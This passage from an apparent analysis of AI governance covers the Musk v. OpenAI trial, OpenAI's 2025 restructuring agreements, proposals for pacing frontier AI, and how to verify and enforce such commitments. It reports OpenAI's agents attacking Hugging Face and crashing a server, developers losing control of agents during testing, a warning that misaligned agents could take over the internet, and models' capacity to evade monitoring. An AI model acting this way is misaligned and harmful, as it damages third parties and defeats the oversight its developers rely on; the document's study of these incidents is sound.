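The strongest evidence against OpenAI came from Brockman's journal. According to The Next Web, he wrote in November 2017 that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to a non-profit structure if it planned to become a benefit corporation months later. This suggests OpenAI's leaders knew what others would think they had promised. It doesn't prove that they made a permanent promise, or that Musk, who knew about the discussions, relied on one.

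The jury never had to answer those questions. On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year time limit. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal. The judge suggested that this would be difficult, because whether Musk had missed the limit was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

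Musk and OpenAI disagreed about when he knew enough to sue, which determined when his three-year period for suing began. He testified that he grasped how far OpenAI had moved from its mission only in 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion. That would have given him until 2025. OpenAI pointed out that its for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft's first $1 billion investment had been public since 2019, which would have put the deadline in 2022.

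### Writing, standing and deadlines

A donor in Musk's position could have avoided much of this with a one-page agreement. Emails and speeches about a shared mission leave room to argue over whether anyone promised anything. A grant agreement should state the purpose of the gift, which structural changes need the donor's consent, and what happens if the recipient makes those changes without it.

Donors also need standing, the legal right to bring a case. The usual view is that state authorities, not individual donors, enforce a charity's duties. Because Musk lost on timing, the court never settled whether a donor to a non-profit AI developer can challenge its conversion. California's attorney general had declined to join his suit, so no public official was there to argue the case if Musk lacked standing. A contract can give both the donor and another charity the right to sue.

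Time limits for suing are especially dangerous for cooperative actors, who tend to wait and give the other side the benefit of the doubt. A donor should record the date of every important change, such as a new subsidiary or a large investment, and ask a lawyer each time whether the time limit has started to run. If the two sides want to talk first, they can sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the time limit while they talk. A recipient that wants to talk but refuses to sign one may be hoping the time will run out.

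A clause for a large gift might read as follows. The figures are suggestions.

> **Control.** The recipient will keep any company built on this work under the control of a non-profit with the purpose stated above. It will give the donor 90 days' written notice of any plan to weaken that control. If it proceeds without the donor's written consent, it will transfer 5% of the company's shares to the charity named in this agreement. The donor and that charity may each enforce this clause in court.

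The clause specifies shares because a refund would be too small to deter anyone. By the time of the trial, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and Musk's $38 million was less than 0.005% of that. The notice also shows when the donor learned of the plan. OpenAI might have refused such a clause, but Musk supplied more than a quarter of its early donations, and his leverage was greatest before he gave the money.

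### The agreements with California and Delaware

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to let a new public benefit corporation run its whole business. Directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit would have lost control and done charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

Attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, who both investigated OpenAI's plans, had the legal standing that Musk's case left in doubt. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

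In May 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had intervened, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control. In a letter to the California attorney general's office that month, OpenAI (2025) said that it was meeting all its legal obligations and would continue to, and that many of its opponents' legal arguments failed when the facts were described fairly.

The two attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to object to a revised plan. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the conversion, counted 20 concessions in the agreements and compared the result with what came before.

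| | Structure from 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the non-profit control? | Management of the company | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Safety and security decisions and the choice of directors |
| Does the non-profit govern AGI? | Yes | No | Only through the powers above |
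| What is its financial stake? | About 2%, plus all profit above the cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years |

The coalition thought the result contradicted OpenAI's charitable mission but was much better than the first proposal. It also worried that the right to extra shares would reward the non-profit for favouring speed over caution.

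Under the agreements, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. A Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit's board can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but may attend all of that board's meetings. The company must report publicly on its mission every year, and its senior staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter.

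OpenAI's non-profit appoints the company's directors through special Class N shares. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the non-profit would keep this power even if it sold its 26% stake. The company also needs the non-profit's approval for any change to its stated mission and any sale of material assets.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court and can end only if both parties, the attorney general and OpenAI, consent in writing. Donors, employees and members of the public can report a breach, but the text gives them no right to sue. It also sets no penalty for a breach, so a court would have to decide the remedy.

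The agreement leaves several important decisions to OpenAI. The non-profit's board may give up its Class N shares. It must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, but doesn't need the attorney general's approval. Two thirds of the company's shareholders can also dismiss directors, although they can't remove more than a third of the board in a year. The company's board judges whether its own members are independent. The public can't read the 2024 resolution that defines the safety committee's powers. The Charter's promise to help a rival is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain argues that the promise therefore doesn't legally bind the company.

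### The first year under the agreements

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed 20 commitments in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. It found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because there was no public evidence either way. It found partial compliance with one, called one uncertain, thought it too early to judge two, and listed three as potential breaches.

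The most serious of the three was the rule that only the mission may count in safety decisions. The review noted that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI resumed such tests on July 7, after the agents crashed a server. This suggests poor judgement, but it doesn't show that anyone put profit first. The coalition's own wording was cautious, and it said it could not tell whether the safety committee knew of the earlier problems.

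The coalition also found no sign that the non-profit had any staff to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. The company has to provide whatever staff and resources the non-profit reasonably needs, and the non-profit's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable. That is a strong control right, but it only helps if the board asks for the staff and resources.

The third potential breach concerned the independence of the company's directors. Six of the non-profit's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, and five of those six held no management post. All six also sat on the company's board. OpenAI may still be complying, because the agreement lets the company's board decide which ties matter.

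The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. OpenAI* that it had formally requested two model delays, that its requests for more information had caused others, and that the company hadn't resisted. His testimony counts against the campaigner Robert Weissman's description of the non-profit's control as "illusory" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). But nobody has published which models the committee delayed or for how long. If the delays cost the company little, they don't show whether it would accept one that cost billions.

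OpenAI has since met one of the demands in the review. On September 9 it appointed Christiano to the non-profit's board and the safety committee, but not to the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreement's first year, accepts that this satisfied the requirement for a second independent director about six weeks before the deadline. A single word could change what this requirement demands. California's text says that one "current" director will serve only on the non-profit's board, which could mean that an existing director had to leave the company's board. Delaware's requires only two directors who don't serve on both boards, so adding a new one was enough.

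In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can't yet judge OpenAI this way on the eight commitments that the coalition could only presume it was keeping.

OpenAI's public defence has mostly been about the Hugging Face attack itself. OpenAI said the safety committee would oversee its investigation. At the trial in May, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the non-profit had its own safety researchers. He described the non-profit as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. The coalition thought this ignored the non-profit's duty of oversight, but Taylor may only have meant that the non-profit doesn't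 do the technical work.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the non-profit and the company, and accuses them of misleading the public and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

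The state also says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material, although the 2025 agreement promised the attorney general timely information about the company's operations. OpenAI said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The company also said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards.

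Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could have used against a company that had promised him nothing. The maximum penalty for unfair competition is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000. A court might instead count every customer OpenAI misled, which could produce a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes to its conduct, which would probably matter more to a company of its size.

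### Who can undo each safeguard

Donors, founders and officials have tried several ways to hold AI companies to their missions. Before relying on one, a cooperative actor should ask who could remove it or make it useless.

| Safeguard | Example | Who can undo or defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Board seat | Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI | A majority of the board, or staff and investors who threaten to leave |
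| Veto | The safety committee's power to halt a release | The non-profit's board, after notifying the attorneys general |
| Trust | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company and trustees together, or a large enough majority of shareholders |
| Public enforcer | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | A successor who loses interest or agrees to end the deal |
| Money in stages | SoftBank's investment in OpenAI | A rival funder who offers money on easier terms |

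SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed in March 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. It kept the right to cut its contribution sharply if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. SoftBank could enforce this condition by withholding its own money, whereas Musk had to persuade a court to undo what OpenAI had already done. A foundation could similarly use staged payments to protect a mission. But its leverage ends with the last payment, and a company with many investors may not need its money.

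Anthropic's trust has more lasting power because its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, help choose its directors. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. The trust therefore protects the mission better against managers acting alone than against managers whom shareholders support.

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compared Google, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and concluded that all three end up putting money ahead of mission whenever the two conflict. That is too sweeping, because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms at considerable risk to its business. But its chief executive, Amodei, announced that refusal, so it doesn't show that the trust could have forced reluctant managers to refuse.

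Several safeguards protect a mission better than one only if different people control them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a group of directors will fail to defend the mission when doing so becomes expensive. If that group controls two safeguards, the chance that both fail is still 30%, but it falls to 9% if an independent group, equally likely to fail, controls one of them. OpenAI's non-profit has a veto on safety and the power to choose the company's directors, but nine of the non-profit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Replacing some of those nine with people who have no role in the company would probably protect the mission more than giving the non-profit's present board another veto.

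## Agreements among rival developers and states to slow down

A board willing to halt a dangerous model has to consider what rivals will do. If they carry on, the company may lose customers, staff and investors, and a less careful developer may release something just as dangerous a few months later. Every developer could therefore sincerely prefer a slower race without any of them slowing down. Governments have the same worry about other governments.

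### The exposed position of whoever slows first

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that cooperates alone gets 0 while its rival gets 5. How much a developer would lose by slowing down alone depends on the advantages of being first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, lists several. The first company to develop a technology can protect it with patents or secrecy, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers. But a later company can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, so the leader's advantage may be smaller than it seems.

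A developer that is well ahead can slow down for a while without being overtaken. Suppose it is six months ahead of its nearest rival and halves its speed. The rival catches up after 12 months, during which the leader has done six months' work, so the leader has gained six extra months for safety. If the leader instead slows to three quarters of its speed, the rival takes 24 months to catch up, and the leader does 18 months' work, again gaining six months. However the leader spreads the slowdown, the time it gains equals its lead, assuming that the rival keeps a constant speed and doesn't copy its work.

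The same limit applies to countries. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. If they slowed down more than that, he thinks, Chinese projects would pull ahead and endanger national security.

A conditional commitment can protect a developer that is willing to slow down. It might promise, "We will slow down from 1 March if our three largest rivals sign the same promise by then, and for as long as an outside evaluator confirms that all four of us are keeping it." If a rival refuses to sign, the developer has given up nothing. If all four sign and the checks work, each gets 3 instead of 1. The arrangement resembles tit-for-tat, except that nobody has to slow down first.

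If an agreement can take effect only after certain named parties join, each of them can block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, and a few hold-outs have kept it from taking effect for more than a quarter of a century. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed only 11 ratifications, from states that accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. It took effect in 1989, less than two years after it was adopted. Developers could similarly let an agreement take effect once companies that hold most of the computing power used for frontier models have signed. One hold-out then couldn't block the agreement, although it could still overtake the companies that had signed.

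When a developer's promise to slow down depends on what its rivals do, someone other than the signatories should decide whether the condition has been met. Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy makes some of its promises depend on what competitors do, but leaves Anthropic to judge what they are doing. A developer that expects at least one rival to refuse can also offer to stop if everyone else does, expecting never to have to. Its offer is more believable if it lets inspectors in before the others have signed.

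### Five factors that help rivals cooperate

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation between developers more likely. Four correspond to payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, and the fifth, trust, corresponds to each player's estimate of what the other will do.

| Factor | What it means | In the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Developers expect one another to cooperate | A high estimated chance of cooperation |
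| Shared upside | All gain a lot if all cooperate | A higher reward than 3 |
| Low exposure | A developer loses little by cooperating alone | A better result than 0 |
| Low advantage | A developer gains little by exploiting the others | A lower temptation than 5 |
| Shared downside | All lose a lot if nobody cooperates | A worse result than 1 |

Trust alone isn't enough, because even a developer that is certain its rival will slow down gets 5 by racing and only 3 by slowing down too. But suppose a penalty reduces the 5 to 2. If the developer thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, it expects 3p from slowing down and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Slowing down is then better if p is more than one half.

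A developer needs less trust in its rival if it has less to lose from being cheated. If the agreement lets a developer resume full speed as soon as inspectors catch a rival cheating, being cheated might leave it with a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0. It would then do better to slow down if it thought there was more than a one-third chance that its rival would too. An easy exit may therefore help persuade a nervous developer to join, as long as the developer can't leave on suspicion alone.

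Askell and colleagues suggest that developers correct harmful misconceptions about AI development, work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight, and create incentives to follow safety standards. They also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. For example, a developer that expects its rivals to cheat has a reason to cheat first.

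### Making cheating unprofitable

An agreement deters a developer that cares only about its own gain if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain from cheating. If cheating brings 100 and the penalty is 300, the chance of detection must be more than one in three. If the chance is only 20%, the average penalty is 60, so the developer still gains 40 on average by cheating.

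This assumes that the cheater keeps the 100 and that inspectors never punish the innocent. The table shows how the required chance of detection changes under other assumptions, with the gain fixed at 100.

| Situation | Detection must exceed |
|---|---|
| The cheater keeps the gain and pays 300 | 33% |
| The cheater loses the gain and pays 300 | 25% |
| Half of the cheaters who are caught avoid the penalty of 300 | 67% |
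| Inspectors wrongly fine 5% of honest developers 300 | 38% |
| The cheater keeps the gain and pays 80 | No rate is high enough |
| The cheater loses the gain and pays 80 | 56% |

The last two rows matter most for AI. If a lead in AI is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, no ordinary fine would exceed the gain from cheating. Inspectors might still deter cheating if they could catch it early and stop the developer from using the resulting model.

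A secret training run can also finish before inspectors find it. If inspectors have a 5% chance of discovering a run each month, they have only a 14% chance of catching one that lasts three months, and they need eight months to have more than a one-in-three chance. An agreement should therefore require developers to keep records that inspectors can examine after a run has finished.

### From a staff letter to a White House accord

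The first of the 2026 appeals, the employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on July 28. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the early signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. It called for an international effort to develop pacing tools but not yet for a slowdown, so no company risked a loss by signing.

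The leaders of the largest developers went further on September 12, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. That morning Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for slower progress. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He thought even one or two extra years of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

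Amodei proposed three steps. Anthropic would immediately commit to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, whether or not its rivals did the same. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance. He said that pacing progress did not mean halting training.

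Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, endorsed the essay within about an hour. Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development. That evening Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman promised to match Anthropic's access for evaluators. He welcomed the idea of federal safety standards, but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared both companies to slow down without waiting for the government. According to Berkowitz, Sacks wrote that otherwise their calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to shape regulation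 for their own benefit) or an election-season trick.

The appeals soon led to a lawsuit. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on September 21 that an antitrust suit accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. The plaintiffs treated the September 12 statements as evidence of a deal, while Sacks doubted that the companies meant to slow down at all.

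On September 29 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules, though webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that it left open the possibility of later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the message as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The terms in these reports concern how companies supervise their models, not how quickly they develop new ones.

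### Checking how companies use their chips

Developers and researchers spent much of November discussing what a binding limit could measure. One option is computing power, because training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job they run on their chips, including its purpose and the chip-hours it used. The public would see how much of the total went to making models more capable. In the paper's example, this share falls from 66% without pacing to 20% with it, and serving customers takes 51%.

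A company could cheat by leaving jobs out of the log or labeling them misleadingly. Dean and Larsen accept that a determined cheat could defeat their basic method, but think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reported 20% could actually be using 26%, still far below 66%.

Research is hard to label as safety or capabilities work because much of it serves several purposes. A company that trains a model to detect mistakes in computer code might call this safety work, but the same training could improve its coding products. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would count doubtful cases as capabilities work. Counting everything a company does would be even simpler and would leave nothing to relabel, but it would also limit safety research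 and public access to models, which Westover and Sheffield want to protect.

Anthropic has started to publish some of the necessary information in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how the company divides its computing power, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well the company oversees its agents. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures. The figures could serve as a baseline for judging whether the company later slows down, as long as it doesn't change how it defines them.

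### Can a single score tell developers when to stop?

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring the models themselves by their perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely pieces. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They measure the loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text.

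The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that Pachocki, the chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to cross a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would define the required progress in advance, such as a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Models have become more capable as their loss has fallen. The article reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expected more transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68.

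*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate but less than five months at the newer one, so negotiators might have very little time to agree on a limit before a developer crossed it.

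They would also need a common test. OpenAI measures loss on its own private code. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide words into more pieces, which lowers the loss per piece. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 1.2. If one treats the word as a single piece and the other splits it in two, their average losses per piece are 1.2 and 0.6. An outside body could avoid this problem by measuring every model's total loss on the same hidden text.

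A developer could also make its score worse on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might need to read the training code and data to find subtler ones.

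On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded by publishing the company's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he welcomed Pachocki's proposal but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

A limit on loss alone would have stopped OpenAI's own GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5.

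Kaplan also warned that such a limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan proposed that developers also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss if a reasonable third party judges compliance. Their greater concern is that developers would keep discovering better training methods without using them. A company that broke the agreement, or anyone who stole the methods, could then make very rapid progress. The gain from cheating in the detection condition would therefore grow over time. If it doubled from 100 to 200 while the penalty stayed at 300, the chance of detection would have to exceed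 two thirds, instead of one third, to deter cheating.

An agreement that combined several measures would be harder to cheat on. If three independent checks each had a 15% chance of catching a violation, together they would have a 39% chance, which is enough to deter cheating in the original example. But a secret data centre could defeat all three. Protecting employees who report violations would therefore be valuable too, because a company can hide chips from inspectors more easily than from the people who run them.

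### What had the developers agreed by early December?

By early December 2026 the developers had made many statements in favour of slowing down but had not announced a joint agreement to do so.

| Date in 2026 | Statement or document | What companies promised | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 28 | Employees' letter | Nothing | Nobody |
| September 12 | Leaders' statements | Access for evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Evaluators, once they had contracts |
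| September 29 | White House Accord | Controls, audits and board oversight | Nobody, unless it became law |
| November 22 | Pachocki's common limits | Nothing yet | Nobody |
| December 4 | Kaplan's response | Nothing yet | Nobody |

In a second essay published in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pace progress at the frontier. He described Anthropic's actions as first steps towards voluntarily following this framework, which the company hoped to formalise over time.

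According to The Rupture Brief, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on November 30 that OpenAI had already unilaterally paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". They named no outsider who had verified this, and a past pause does not oblige the company to pause again.

There was no common numerical limit with a starting date, an independent judge and a penalty. Without these, a developer that slowed down in December would have been about as exposed as one that slowed down in July. The main advance was that OpenAI and Anthropic had both published data they would normally have kept from each other.

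### Sincere warnings or good business?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei called for slower development when Anthropic was winning the race. The company was preparing its share offering and had made a profit for two quarters in a row. If every developer slowed down, the leader could keep its place at lower cost. Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that the industry should not regulate itself.

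The companies also had political reasons to act. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that a public commitment to safety might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set.

Critics can find a commercial motive for almost any developer that supports a slowdown. They can say that a leading company wants to protect its lead, or that a company that is behind wants time to catch up. The existence of a motive is therefore weak evidence about whether a particular leading company is sincere.

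What a company gives up is more informative. OpenAI's decision to postpone its share offering could be a costly signal, although a company might also postpone one because of a lawsuit, an investigation or doubts about the price. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the loss figures would help competitors. Anthropic opened itself to evaluators before its rivals had agreed to do the same. None of these steps required a company to stay behind a competitor for long.

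Amodei's position on legislation is also evidence that he is not seeking regulatory capture. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. He also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with federal rules. A company that wanted regulation mainly for its own protection would probably want federal rules to override stricter state laws and compliance to protect it from liability.

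Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is still racing. Amodei argues that a leading company can get others to adopt better safety practices, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. His argument gives Anthropic an attractive reason to stay ahead. He may sincerely believe it, but a strategic actor could also use it to call for a slower race while trying to win.

Future conduct could help show which of the two readings is right. A sincere leader should be willing to accept a limit that binds its own company first, even one that lets rivals catch up, while a developer trying to protect its lead would prefer rules that slow the companies behind it. OpenAI could let an evaluator examine its September records and publish which training runs stopped, for how long, and whether the chips moved to other capabilities work. Anthropic could publish every quarter how it divides its computing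 power, using the same definitions each time.

It will also matter whether the companies still support limits after their share offerings, and whether their lobbyists ask for the same rules as their chief executives. By early December, the evidence fitted a mix of real concern and commercial interest better than pure deception. A government can act without first determining the companies' motives, because a well-designed agreement would have to restrain insincere signatories anyway.

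### When antitrust law blocks a slowdown

Competitors who agree on how much to produce or when to release products risk violating antitrust law. If four companies agreed to delay better models while charging the same for subscriptions, customers could reasonably suspect a cartel. In the United States, private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses.

A good motive is not a complete defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which the society argued would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that an industry's belief that competition was harmful did not entitle it to override that choice. Courts could rule similarly against honest developers who agreed on a training limit by themselves.

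Antitrust law exists partly because companies can use cooperation as a cover for delay. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the leading American carmakers of conspiring for years to hold back the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled the case without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers could likewise agree to slow work on expensive safeguards along with dangerous research, and describe both as responsible pacing.

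Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a 2007 Supreme Court decision, the plaintiffs in the September suit must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement between competitors, not merely parallel conduct such as similar public statements. Musk's and Altman's endorsements of Amodei's essay were public, and companies may decide separately that a competitor is right. Private messages that fixed release dates or training limits would be much stronger evidence. American law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for regulation, which makes the July letter legally safer than a private pact.

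Altman and Amodei were both partly right. As Altman said, a company can admit evaluators or pause its own training without an antitrust exemption. But an agreement between companies to limit progress is legally riskier, which supports Amodei's request for government help. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a proposed agreement, but a favourable answer wouldn't prevent customers from suing.

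A law could protect honest coordination without giving developers a general exemption. It could let a public agency set the limit after hearing from smaller companies and customers, and require inspectors to keep each developer's secrets from the others. It could also forbid discussion of prices, customers or wages, and make the limit expire unless the agency renewed it. These conditions would deny a would-be cartel much of what it wanted but would barely hinder developers that wanted only to slow dangerous work.

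### Talks between the United States and China

No American law can bind Chinese developers, and Amodei's September essay treated an agreement with China as the hardest step. ABC News reports that he thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to achieve. He thought shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. He compared such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles.

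The comparison with Cold War arms control helps explain why each side might accept a cap, but compliance would be harder to check. The United States and the Soviet Union could count missile silos from satellites. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions. No court could punish a violation either, so the main penalty would be that the other side stopped complying.

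The 2026 talks between the US and China fell far short of an agreement to limit the pace of AI development. In September the White House announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei cites a White House fact sheet for the incident channel, so the US has put that step in writing. Such a channel can help prevent an accident from turning into a conflict, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

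Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Until the two governments publish agreed wording, neither can cite it if it believes the other has broken the promise.

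## Responding when a promise is broken

Even with a promise in writing, a party must decide how to respond when the other side breaks it. Ignoring the breach encourages another, but a public accusation over an honest mistake can ruin a useful relationship. It makes sense to start with responses that take little effort and are easy to reverse, because these often settle the matter and produce the evidence needed for stronger ones.

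### Seven steps, from checking the facts to leaving

Suppose a developer promised an evaluator the full written reasoning of a new model by June 1, and on June 3 the evaluator has only summaries.

The evaluator should begin by writing down the developer's exact words, what it received and when it noticed the difference. This takes a few hours and may reveal a simple mistake, such as files sent to the wrong address. The evaluator should do this before it loses access to the messages that prove its case. Employees are at greater risk of losing access than outsiders, since a company can lock their accounts in minutes. But an employee who copies confidential files to prepare for a dispute gives the company a good reason to fire them. Keeping a private record of dates and conversations, without confidential details, is safer.

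The evaluator should then ask for a written explanation and set a deadline for it. This lets an honest partner correct its mistake without embarrassment, and the evaluator should forgive an occasional accident. But it also shows a dishonest partner what the evaluator knows and gives it time to prepare a story. If the harm is only days away, it is too late to ask for an explanation.

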